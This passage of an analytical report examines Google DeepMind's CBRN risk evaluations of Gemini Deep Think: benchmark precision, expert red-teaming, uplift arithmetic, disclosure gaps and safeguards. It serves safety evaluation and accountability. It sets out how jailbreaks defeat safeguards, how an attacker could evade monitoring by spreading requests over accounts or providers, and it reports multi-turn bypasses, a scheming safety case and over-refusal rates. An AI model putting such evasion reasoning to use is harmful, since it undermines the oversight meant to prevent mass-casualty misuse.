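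When FutureHouse released the benchmark, people did much better than every available model on nearly all of it. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) reported one narrow exception, on questions about tables. The people could use any tool except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools.

The human baseline is least reliable for Cloning Scenarios. The questions took so much work that the testers often did not think them worth the time, and Rodriques warned that the baseline might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists. Top models have since passed this baseline without tools, according to *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a comparison of 27 models. A biologist with enough time and a reason to try might still beat them.

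Epoch AI objects that FutureHouse did not design LAB-Bench to measure dangerous abilities. It is unclear how closely the artificial errors in ProtocolQA resemble the mistakes people make in a lab. An attacker could also look up the correct version of a public protocol, so a model that spots the error may not help them much.

### The WMDP questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is the most directly concerned with weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted a public test that would not itself help an attacker, so academics and consultants wrote four-option questions on subjects close to the dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. An early version had 4,157 questions, including a large set on cybersecurity. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, gives a later count of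 1,273 questions for biology and 408 for chemistry, the two subjects Google used.

A proxy test is useful only if its scores track scores on the material it stands in for. To check this, Li and colleagues tested two open models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Their scores were similar on these and the published questions, both before and after the researchers tried to remove the hazardous knowledge from the models. This is some evidence that the published questions are a good proxy, but both models were far weaker than Deep Think.

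The benchmark was never very hard for language models. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, already answered 65.5% of the biology questions correctly, and the larger Yi-34B answered 76.3%. In these experiments, Li and colleagues compared the models with random guessing and GPT-4, not with human experts, so the results don't show how well a biologist would do.

Epoch AI thinks many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than practical work. Li and colleagues themselves wrote that some of the biology questions mainly cover knowledge that a low-skilled person could easily find online. A high score is therefore limited evidence of uplift.

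### The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, repeated the comparison for Google's next major model. Gemini 3 Pro made statistically significant gains on LAB-Bench, with a notable improvement over Deep Think on Cloning Scenarios. Its score on the virology test showed no statistically significant change. Google again gave the scores only in a chart.

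Gemini 3 Pro therefore scored higher than Deep Think on one benchmark and about the same on another. Yet Google placed Deep Think at the CBRN alert threshold and later, under a revised framework, placed Gemini 3 Pro below it. The multiple-choice scores cannot explain that difference, because judged on them alone, Gemini 3 Pro would seem at least as concerning. Google based the original alert mostly on expert red-teaming, in which specialists worked through attack scenarios with the model, and on Deep Think's general capabilities.

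### How precise are the scores?

A multiple-choice score combines knowledge with luck. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses every time will get about 25 right. A model that knows 40 answers and guesses the other 60 will get about 55. If it can also rule out two wrong options on each of those 60 questions, it will get about 70, although it still knows only 40 answers. Rodriques noticed this kind of elimination in LAB-Bench, and recommended also giving models questions without options and grading the answers by hand.

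Some WMDP questions make sense only with their answer choices. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous material out of training data, used o3 to pick out the biology questions that a model could answer without seeing the choices.

In LAB-Bench, a model may choose "Insufficient information" instead of an answer. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a public version of the test, therefore measures both accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts 10 of 33 questions and gets 8 right has a precision of 80% but an accuracy of 24%. Google's scores appear to be accuracy, since it reported the proportion of correct responses.

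Models may also favour an option because of its position. If the correct answer were option A in 40 of the 100 questions, a model that always chose A would score 40% without any knowledge. For Deep Think, Google ran each benchmark 100 times with the options shuffled and reported the average score. With enough shuffled runs, a model that always chose A would average about 25%. Averaging also reduces the effect of randomness in a model's replies.

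Even with shuffling, a score based on few questions is imprecise. The standard error measures how far a score is likely to be from the one a model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. It is usually calculated as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. For a score of 50% on 100 questions, this gives √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The model's score on an unlimited supply could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

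The 10,000 answers from 100 runs of the same 100 questions are not independent, so the standard error is not the half a point that 10,000 independent answers would give. If a model always gets the same 50 questions right and the other 50 wrong, it will score exactly 50% in every run, and the repeats will add no information about how it would do on new questions. If its answers vary between runs, repetition reduces the error from that variation, but not the error from which questions happen to be on the test.

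The table applies the formula to the public LAB-Bench questions, as counted by Inspect Evals, and to the WMDP questions.

| Test | Number of questions | Standard error at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 8.7 points |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 4.8 points |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 2.5 points |
| SeqQA | 600 | 2.0 points |
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 1.4 points |

Cloning Scenarios, where Google reported a notable gain for Gemini 3 Pro, is by far the smallest of these tests. FutureHouse wrote 41 questions for it but made only 33 public, keeping the rest private to detect models that had trained on the public ones. Each public question counts for about three percentage points.

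Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than the table might suggest. Suppose a new model gets 55 of 100 questions right and an old one gets 45. If they had taken separate tests, the standard error of the 10-point gain would be about 7 points, and the gain could easily be chance. If they took the same test and differed on only 20 questions, with the new model right on 15 and the old one right on 5, the standard error would be about 4.4 points, and chance would be a much less likely explanation.

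In its discussion of the Gemini 3 Pro results, Google did not explain how it tested for significance. If it treated repeated answers to the same question as independent, it would have overstated its confidence in the LAB-Bench gains. The virology result of "no significant change" does not mean that the two models were equally good, because Gemini 3 Pro could have improved by a few points without the test detecting it.

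### Why a low score is more informative than a high one

As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google treated the knowledge these questions test as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. Li and colleagues make the same argument about WMDP, and add that a high-scoring model may not reason well enough to combine separate facts into a sequence of steps.

The logic is sound, but a low score is less reassuring if the model refused to answer questions or knew more than it showed in its answers, or if the questions left out important knowledge.

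Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that existing biological benchmarks leave important things out. Separate questions often miss the links between the parts of an attack, some of which are not strictly biological. The benchmarks do not distinguish between attackers of different ability. Most also measure whether a model answers correctly, not whether it helps more than traditional sources would.

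Their remaining criticism is that benchmark writers often avoid the most dangerous subjects, and so may misjudge what a model knows about them. The WMDP test with withheld questions is some evidence against this, at least for biology and for weaker models. Nothing similar answers the complaint about uplift, because multiple-choice tests have no web-search group for comparison.

### What is left once models beat the experts?

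A test can still tell models apart after they outscore experts. On VCT, o3 scored roughly twice as high as the experts but still got more than half of the questions wrong, which left plenty of room for better models to score higher. Anthropic had called the test saturated because Claude Opus 4 exceeded the expert baseline, but Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake. WMDP's biology questions are less useful for comparing top models, whose scores were already levelling off near the maximum in the comparison of 27 models.

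The larger problem is that Google's inference is reassuring only when a model scores low. Once every leading model scores high, Google needs other evidence that any of them is safe. Models with high scores could also pose very different levels of danger. Epoch AI gives more weight to VCT because it is difficult and draws on practical virology. Epoch considers a score above the experts' a credible sign that a model could help an amateur, but is generally sceptical of inferring uplift from this kind of question.

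Harder tests can restore some of the lost information. LAB-Bench's lead author and his colleagues built a successor, *LABBench2*, with more than 1,900 tasks (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026). Most tasks require models to write their own answers, and some also require them to find the right paper or work from a file. They found that models' accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the matching parts of the original.

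Models were especially poor at finding information in specialised databases, so the loss of answer options does not explain all of that fall. But the fall is still a strong reason not to read a high LAB-Bench score as competence in realistic research. In 2024, Rodriques expected that a model with high accuracy on Cloning Scenarios would be a valuable assistant to molecular biologists. The successor requires models to design a whole cloning procedure, which software then checks. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that even this leaves out the laboratory work.

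SecureBio has also built a newer test, modelled on VCT, which covers practical methods that its experts consider essential in any molecular biology laboratory. Such tests may in turn become too easy, and developers will need to keep replacing them.

### Are the tests still worth running?

Epoch AI's analysis, published between the releases of Claude Opus 4 and Deep Think, estimated that benchmarks made up about 80% of Google's biological risk evaluations, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. The figure for Google is rough because it came from only five evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google added expert red-teaming for Deep Think. Even so, Google had relied heavily on a type of test that was becoming less able to show that a model was safe.

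Companies' other tests were often harder to assess because the companies published so little about them. Epoch AI accepted that some secrecy was necessary, but found that companies also withheld details that seemed harmless, such as the range of possible scores. It added that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since evidence of danger may bring extra safety work.

Epoch AI also considered two objections from people who doubt that language models add much biological risk. The objections are that written tests do not measure the hand skills people learn through laboratory practice, and that they barely cover the difficulty of getting access to a suitable laboratory. Epoch AI thought both had some force but were not decisive, because virologists do not seem to rank hand skills far above the other obstacles and many people already have laboratory access. It concluded that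 the existing tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that the risk was plausible enough to justify Anthropic's precautions.

The best reason to keep multiple-choice tests is that they are quick and easy to run. A computer can mark them, so a company can test every new version of a model, and the results are easy to compare over time and between companies. Expert assessments take much longer. An unexpected jump in scores would be a reason to bring in the experts sooner, and a low score from a small model might make a full assessment unnecessary. Google already uses automated benchmarks of general ability to help decide whether a new version needs another round of early warning evaluations. The biology questions suit the same role, as long as Google does not treat a small change in score as proof that nothing important has changed.

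## What did the experts and outside testers find?

The CBRN alert depended on expert judgement because multiple-choice scores could not show whether Deep Think would help someone carry out an attack. Specialists graded the model's written answers, fifteen experts worked through attack scenarios with it, and outside groups ran their own tests. Google DeepMind said the scenario work and the model's general capabilities were the main reason for the alert.

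### Open-ended questions

Google asked Deep Think written questions about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as it had with earlier Gemini models. It left open-ended questions about chemical weapons to the outside testers.

Deep Think often gave more detailed answers than earlier models to the same questions, and sometimes more accurate ones. Extra detail helps a user only if it is accurate. In some domains, which Google DeepMind did not name, some answers were also more precise and realistic, and a user might have been able to act on them. But the model did not consistently or completely get a user through all the bottleneck steps.

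Google had said almost the same about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it placed below the alert threshold. The main difference is the word "all". Google wrote of "key bottleneck stages" for 2.5 Pro and "all key bottleneck steps" for Deep Think. The Deep Think wording could also describe a model that reliably gets a user past some of the steps, though this may only be a change of phrasing. Either way, the answers to these questions do not explain why Google judged the two models so differently.

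### Expert red-teaming

For Deep Think, Google added an exercise in which eight of its own experts and seven from outside worked through specific attack scenarios with the model. They considered everything an attacker with few resources would need. Google chose scenarios where its regular tests and the model's performance had already given early signs of concern.

Google then surveyed the experts on how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the attacker would save. The experts thought the model helped substantially more than web searches with some steps toward an attack. They disagreed about how likely an attack would be to succeed without the model. Google DeepMind published no figures for the change in the chance of success, and did not report what the experts said about time.

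This is the strongest evidence in the card because an expert who follows a scenario from start to finish can ask follow-up questions and notice when help with one step makes the next one easier.

But the experts estimated the uplift rather than measuring it. To measure it, Google would have needed to compare people who had the model with similar people who had only the web. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-teaming is valuable for showing that a model can do something dangerous, but cannot by itself establish whether the model systematically helps non-experts.

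Focusing on scenarios where there are already signs of trouble makes sense for an early warning, but it means the experts probably saw the model at its most helpful. Their finding may therefore not hold for other kinds of attack.

Both the model and the test were new, which also makes the finding harder to interpret. Google reported no such exercise by its own testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the same fifteen experts had worked through the same scenarios with 2.5 Pro, they might have found substantial uplift too. Google DeepMind wrote that its evolving evaluations had made it better at identifying areas of significant uplift. Deep Think's higher benchmark scores suggest that the model accounts for part of the change, but Google published no comparison showing how much.

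Google also did not explain how it weighed the model's general capabilities against the experts' findings. It may have considered those capabilities because a model that reasons better over many steps may be better at combining separate pieces of advice into a plan.

### Outside testing

Google also had a few specialist groups test Deep Think using their own methods. They had only interim results when Google launched the model. They found that it was good at distilling complex questions and handling abstract ideas, that it planned better, and that its technical help was specific and sometimes actionable. But its responses varied and occasionally contained inconsistencies or mistakes that only an expert would notice.

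Mistakes of that kind may stop a beginner who follows a wrong instruction, but a trained biologist with little money might catch the error. The protection also shrinks as models become more accurate.

Google DeepMind said the interim results showed some increase in capabilities, with some limitations similar to those of earlier Gemini models. This is compatible with the finding of "substantial uplift", though it sounds milder, because a model can help a great deal with certain steps and still fail to provide a full set of working instructions. Still, someone who read only the outside results would be less inclined to think that Deep Think had reached the critical level.

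Google compared this testing to an external audit. An auditor normally signs its own report, but the public has only Google's summary of this testing. Google also launched the model before the testing had finished and did not say how much remained.

### Why substantial uplift need not mean a likely attack

The danger of "substantial uplift" in some parts of an attack depends on the other parts. Suppose an attack has four steps, all of which must succeed. The table gives invented figures for one person's chance of completing each step after completing the earlier ones.

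| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3, the bottleneck | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole attack | 1% | 3.6% |

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each of the four steps. Without the model, that is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. The model improves the person's chances at the first two steps, which raises the total to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.036, or 3.6%. The person is then 3.6 times as likely to succeed, but will still fail more than 96% of the time.

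Now suppose the third step is much harder, with a chance of success of only 0.001. The model still makes overall success 3.6 times as likely, but this raises the chance only from 0.01% to 0.036%.

Two experts who agree about how much the model helps could therefore still differ a hundredfold on how likely an attack is to succeed, only because they disagree about the third step. This is why the disagreement among Google's experts over the baseline matters. Substantial uplift would be much more worrying if most of them thought an attacker had a real chance without the model than if most thought an attack was nearly hopeless.

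The expected number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try. If 100 people tried, it would rise from 1 to 3.6 in the first version of the example and from 0.01 to 0.036 in the harder version. CBRN Uplift Level 1 requires a "substantial increase in ability", but Google does not say whether it measures the increase as a ratio, which is the same in both versions, or as an added chance of success, which is a hundred times larger in the first.

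The example also shows why Google concentrates on bottlenecks. Perfect help with the first two steps would raise their combined chance of success from 0.2 to 1, making the whole attack five times as likely to succeed. Perfect help with the third step would make it ten times as likely, or a thousand times in the harder version. The attack can never be more likely to succeed than its hardest step, however good the help with the other steps. Google did not say whether the experts found substantial uplift at any bottleneck, which would have been the most useful fact to add.

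This simple calculation leaves out time saved, which could also matter. If the model saves enough time on the first two steps for the person to attempt the third step three times, and the attempts are independent, a 10% chance of getting past that step rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The chance of the whole attack succeeding is then nearly 10%, even though the model has given no direct help with the bottleneck. In the harder version, it is only about 0.1%. The experts' unpublished answers about time could therefore change these estimates considerably.

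### What Google left out

Google disclosed enough to show what kind of evidence it had. It gave the number of red-teaming experts, how many came from outside, the kind of attacker they considered and the comparison with web searches. It left out most of what a reader would need to decide whether the evidence justified the alert:

- what finding is enough to put a model at the CBRN alert threshold
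- the experts' estimates of success and time saved, and how widely they differed
- how the specialists scored the open-ended answers, and how Google combined the experts' judgements
- the attack scenarios
- the names of the outside testers

In the same card, Google DeepMind was more open about cyber risk. It reported how many hacking challenges Deep Think solved at each level of difficulty, including 3 of the 13 hardest in one set, so readers could see how much the model still could not do.

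A reporting standard from August 2025, the same month as the card, offers a more systematic comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for what developers should publish about chemical and biological tests, based on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The standard assesses only how well a developer reports its tests, so a report on a badly designed test could still score well.

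STREAM is an imperfect fit for Deep Think because McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks and say it is not sufficient for red-teaming. It also did not exist when Google prepared the card, so Google could not have been expected to follow it. But many of its criteria cover information that anyone would want about an expert assessment.

By those criteria, the card does well in a few places. Google said which version it tested, how that version differed from the released one, that the new safeguards were off, and which evidence counted most.

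Google's reporting is weaker on expert grading. STREAM asks for reports to state who the graders were, how the developer recruited them, whether they knew which answers came from a model and how closely they agreed. Google gave the number of red-teamers but not their fields of expertise. For the open-ended questions, it gave neither the number of graders nor the number of questions.

The card also does not say what results would have changed Google's conclusion, whether Google recorded this before testing, or how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, all of which STREAM asks developers to report. Without the first of these details, readers cannot tell how close Google came to leaving Deep Think below the threshold or to deciding that it had reached the critical level.

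Reports from Google's competitors had gaps as well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. Each had useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on examples of test material and on how the testers had drawn out the models' abilities.

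The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, compared eight developers and credited Google with evaluating all four kinds of weapon, while Anthropic and OpenAI concentrated on biology. It also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had run their final tests on the versions they released, but did not say this about Google.

That assessment is a poor guide to Deep Think, however, because its entry for Google covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it places below the alert threshold, and does not mention that another Google model had reached it. The comparison includes GPT-5, which came out after Deep Think, so the Future of Life Institute made it when the alert was already public.

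### Which omissions does the risk of misuse explain?

Google DeepMind said it withheld details of its threat models to prevent misuse, but it did not give that reason for its other omissions. Preventing misuse is a convincing reason for some of the omissions and a weak one for others.

| Left out of the card | Would publishing it help an attacker? | What Google could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Attack scenarios | Yes | The general type of attacker and the resources assumed |
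| Questions and answers | Often | The number of questions, and an example without its dangerous parts |
| Experts' estimates | Only if broken down by step | The middle estimate and the range across all scenarios |
| Scoring rules | Only where they describe correct answers | The scale, the number of graders and how closely they agreed |
| Alert threshold | Not if it is stated in general terms | The size of gain, or the share of experts, that triggers an alert |
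| Outside testers' names | No | The names of organisations that agree to it |

The experts' estimates need the most care, because separate figures for each step would show an attacker where the model is most useful. A single range across all the scenarios would tell readers a lot while revealing very little to an attacker. An average would be less informative than a range. An average gain of 4 percentage points, for example, could mean that all fifteen experts estimated about 4, or that fourteen estimated zero and one estimated 60.

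Google may have worried that published figures would look more exact than they are. In its later report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of the harm from CBRN scenarios "highly uncertain". But that uncertainty is not a good reason to publish nothing, because Google could have published a range with a warning.

Of the details Google left out, the names of the outside testers are the hardest to justify withholding on grounds of misuse. Some groups may prefer to stay anonymous, perhaps to protect their staff, but Google did not say so. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic and OpenAI both name outside organisations that contributed to their biological tests. SecureBio has also published its own findings on unreleased models, including the models' blind spots on dual-use topics.

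McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show truly dangerous material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The model report would then include that body's statement about what it saw. A report that does this loses no points for omitting the details. The Deep Think card has no such statement, so readers have to take Google's word for the parts it was right to withhold.

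### What a clearer decision rule would look like

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, were much more explicit. They tested an unnamed model before its release and published the rule for deciding whether it had given "material uplift".

They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants, most of whom had a little training in a relevant science. Each participant played a fictional attacker and wrote a plan. One group used only the internet, and another had the model from the start. A third group used only the internet on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. This let them measure how much the model helped with writing a plan separately from how much it helped with improving one.

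Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. At least two technical experts and two specialists in security or terrorism assessed each plan, and another expert stepped in if their scores were too far apart. The experts judged each step as if the earlier ones had succeeded, so each step has its own chance of success, as in the four-step example.

Under the rule, the model gives material uplift if its help improves at least one measure in both of these ways:

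1. The improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, a model that made no difference would still appear to help in about one comparison out of 20.
2. The improvement is at least 10% of the scale. For a chance of success, that means 10 percentage points.

Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones, and only the radiological plans met them. The developers then added safeguards for that domain, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

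The study also shows that good answers are not enough to establish uplift. Experts rated between 19% and 69% of the sampled material, depending on the domain, as at least equal to expert instruction. Yet in three of the four domains, the model did not improve people's plans enough to meet the rule. Google's open-ended questions measured the quality of Deep Think's answers, so their results are not enough to establish uplift either.

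In the published estimates, the technical experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7% for the biological plans written with the model's help, while the security specialists put it at 25%. The answer therefore depends heavily on which experts a company asks. Google's fifteen experts may have disagreed just as much.

Even with an explicit rule, the result can depend on a company's judgement about where to set its thresholds. Gupta and colleagues added a test of reliability, which they found in no other company's framework for CBRN risk, and based its thresholds on how often past plots had succeeded. For delivering a weapon, the threshold was 55% for chemical plans and 7% for radiological ones. The chemical plans scored 11%, so they failed but would have passed under the radiological threshold. Even then, they would have fallen short on material uplift.

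Their main rule would also be too strict for an early warning, because it required the model to help with both writing and revising plans. An attacker who can write a better plan with the model doesn't also need it to be good at revising plans. The chemical plans did improve in some operational respects when participants revised them, but under this rule that did not count as material uplift. An alert is supposed to come before a model is dangerous, so Google would do better to count either kind of help and accept more false alarms.

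The other drawback is cost, since few companies could recruit hundreds of participants before every release. Even this study assessed only written plans, which nobody tried to carry out.

A small expert panel can also follow a written rule. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company tells two government institutes in advance that its model will move into a higher risk category if it meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is that testers find a major increase in the threat in four or more scenarios. Another is that more than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger safeguards.

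Google could have written down conditions like these before its fifteen experts began, then published which ones Deep Think met without describing any of the scenarios. If it had applied the same conditions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it could also have shown how much of the alert was due to the new model and how much to the new test.

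## What safeguards did Google add, and how did it justify them?

Google launched Deep Think with safeguards aimed at CBRN misuse, in addition to general protections such as safety training and filtered training data. It argued in an internal safety case that these safeguards addressed the risks its experts had found. Their design makes sense, but Google published no figures on how well they worked.

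### The safeguards on the card

Google's own specialists and outside partners worked out how an attacker with few resources might try to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind says this threat modelling concentrated on the bottleneck steps. Google can use the results to decide which kinds of help its other safeguards should withhold, so that the model can keep answering most questions about biology and chemistry. If the specialists overlook a route to an attack, the other safeguards will probably be weaker against it.

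Google used what it calls model-level and system-level interventions to withhold that help. It did not describe them further, but developers usually train the model to refuse and put a filter around it. Google said it could update its interventions quickly when it discovered a new kind of misuse. Filters are easier to update quickly than models, which need retraining.

Deep Think's rate limit caps how many prompts one user can send each day, which slows down anyone who keeps rewording a dangerous question to get an answer. A user could send more prompts by opening more accounts, but ten subscriptions would cost $2,500 a month.

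Google also reviews how people have used the model, to catch misuse that the live safeguards miss. An automated system flags prompts and replies that show warning signs, and human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, read them. Since no user is waiting for an answer, the review can use slower and more powerful methods than a live filter. Google also uses it to check the other safeguards and find new types of misuse.

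Dual-use questions make the reviewers' job difficult. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said that the information someone needs for a biological weapon is also what others use to create an antidote or a vaccine, according to a press report summarised by the security news site OODA Loop.

When reviewers confirm an egregious case, Google may disable the account, which interrupts a persistent user and may deter others. A ban is not automatic, since Google DeepMind wrote only that such cases are "subject to potential account enforcement". It did not mention reporting anyone to the police.

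Google also had red teams attack the safeguards. Some were CBRN specialists trying to get dangerous answers. Others looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. A query-specific jailbreak works for only one question, so an attacker has to find a new one for each question and may attract attention while trying. A universal jailbreak works for many questions and could defeat most of the protection at once. Google did not publish the red teams' findings but used them to improve the safeguards.

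These measures protect only the copies of the model that Google runs, so they depend on Google keeping the weights from being stolen. Google said its security against such theft was already in line with RAND SL2.

### Would Google notice an attacker?

Google DeepMind reasoned that building a CBRN weapon is complex and takes a long time, so anyone using the model to make substantial progress would need to interact with it many times. Each interaction gives the safeguards another chance to work.

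This could help even if the monitoring is poor. Suppose the automated system detects only 5% of an attacker's harmful requests. If the requests are independent, the chance of detecting at least one out of 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

That is less reassuring if the attacker uses several accounts. If the 50 requests were spread evenly over ten accounts, the system would have only a 23% chance of flagging each account. It would flag two or three on average, and the attacker could continue with the rest unless Google linked them to the flagged ones. If the attacker sent only 10 requests to Gemini and the remaining 40 to other companies' models, Google's chance of noticing anything would fall to 40%. Google did not say in the card whether it links related accounts or shares warnings with other developers.

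The requests are also unlikely to be independent, because a system that misses one way of asking a question will probably miss it every time. If it never detects the phrasing that half of all attackers use, it can't catch more than half of them, however many questions they ask.

Another weakness of offline review is that closing an account doesn't take back the answers its owner already has. If an attack takes a year to prepare and Google spots the person in the first month, it can still block most of the help. But someone who needs the model for only two or three difficult steps may have what they want before anyone reads the conversation. This second case is realistic, because Google's experts found substantial uplift in only some parts of an attack.

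### The safety case

Because Google had not concluded that Deep Think was at the critical capability level, version 2 of the framework did not yet require a safety case for the model, but Google wrote one anyway. Google DeepMind based the safety case on the safeguards and red-teaming results, and its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before launch.

Google did not publish the safety case. Judging by the card, Google probably argued that attackers need help with certain bottleneck steps, that the interventions block most of that help, that monitoring catches people who keep trying, and that the safeguards held up well enough under red-teaming. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the card contains very little.

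Google has published a safety case for a different risk, scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six examined that argument for about a day a week over three months.

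The reviewers praised the case's clear structure, its openness about some of its weak points, and Google's decision to release the tests behind it. They also found serious gaps. Google had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and guardrails, or what change in the model's behaviour would invalidate the case.

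They also disputed a central premise, that an AI system would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. In the 2024 CrowdStrike outage and the 2012 Knight Capital trading losses, a single faulty software change did enormous damage without stealth.

Several of these criticisms suggest questions about the Deep Think case, such as how much remaining risk Google considered acceptable, whether the case covers the model when it can search the web and run code, and which updates would require a new case. Barrett and colleagues could examine the scheming argument because Google had published it, but they could not tell whether Google had used it to decide on a release or had meant it as research.

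Google would need to redact more from a published CBRN safety case than from one on scheming, because the threat models are sensitive. It could leave out the threat models and still show the structure of the argument and how the safeguards performed.

### What a reader would need to judge it

Four kinds of results would make it possible to assess the safeguards, and the card has none of them for CBRN risk:

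- the share of harmful requests that the model refused, with the safeguards on
- how much time and skill the red teams needed to get past the safeguards, and whether they found a universal jailbreak
- the share of simulated attackers that the monitoring caught, and how long it took
- how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests or flagged innocent users

These numbers are useful only together, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate. Detection also involves a trade-off with false alarms, because real attackers are rare. Suppose 10 out of a million conversations are serious attempts at misuse, and the automated system catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would receive about 1,009 conversations, of which only 9 are real attempts. If Google made the system less sensitive, it might cut the false alarms to 100 but catch only 5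 of the 10 attempts.

Publishing such figures would give an attacker little help as long as Google kept the test questions secret.

The card reports one drawback in Deep Think, which scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on an automated test of how well the model follows instructions while remaining safe. Google DeepMind counts refusals of harmless requests as part of this drop. Deep Think scored 16.3 points better than 2.5 Pro on the main test of content safety for text. Both tests concern Google's general safety policies, which also cover subjects such as hate speech and medical advice, so they do not show how well the CBRN safeguards worked or how many of the unnecessary refusals those safeguards caused.

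### How other Gemini models handle dangerous questions

The best outside evidence on Gemini's refusals comes from SecureBio. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models with 542 expert-written questions. They thought a model should refuse 398 of these for ordinary users and answer the other 144, which were harmless. They asked each question ten times and counted a reply as a refusal if it withheld what the user had asked for.

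Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash refused only about 9% to 12% of the risky requests. This result does not cover Deep Think's extra safeguards, but it suggests a limit on what they could achieve. If 2.5 Pro behaved the same way in August 2025, someone Deep Think refused could have asked 2.5 Pro the same question and probably received an answer, though perhaps a less detailed one.

Google had judged that 2.5 Pro could not get an attacker past the bottlenecks, which gave it a reason to restrict the model less tightly. SecureBio's standard is also stricter than one a developer might choose. Of the 398 risky requests, 149 concern dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues would open to verified scientists.

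Newer Gemini models refused much more often, about 45% to 54% of the time. Marshall and colleagues then retested four leading models on 2 July 2026 and found that three had changed considerably within weeks.

| Model | Risky requests refused in May | Risky requests refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

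Gemini's refusals probably increased because of a new filter around the model. In the first run, none of the refusals came from the developer interface, but in July almost all of them did. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered nearly all the harmless questions, so refusals can increase greatly without affecting ordinary users much. Because of such changes, a single published refusal rate could soon be out of date.

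A strict model gives limited protection when less strict ones are available. The least restrictive model in the study alone answered 95% of the risky requests. Marshall and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so its answers may have been less accurate than a stronger model's. They also found that most of the 52 models always answered one type of dangerous request, which they did not name for safety reasons. Developers can evidently overlook the same risk, and Google's threat modelling could have a similar gap.

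The SecureBio test used single questions and no jailbreaks, so it provides little evidence about persistent users. Cisco researchers got past the safeguards on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude within five turns of conversation, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which cites a Wall Street Journal investigation.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, pose a further problem because ordinary-looking work may hide a dangerous purpose. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports tests of 16 combinations of models and agent software. The models missed many concealed threats and refused a significant share of routine research tasks. Closer reasoning about the biology sometimes uncovered threats that simpler filters had let through, but filters often blocked requests before the agents could do that reasoning.

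### The April 2026 study and Google's response

In a smaller study, *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) found Gemini's answers to harmless science questions more complete than those of ChatGPT or Claude. He then added hints of a harmful purpose to 11 questions, and Gemini often missed them. In four longer conversations with Gemini 3 models, he obtained information that he thought Google should have withheld.

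One of those conversations took place in Google Search's AI Mode with a user who was not logged in. Google cannot apply its usual account enforcement to such users, and it is harder to link their sessions. It could still filter the replies, so live safeguards matter more for this kind of access.

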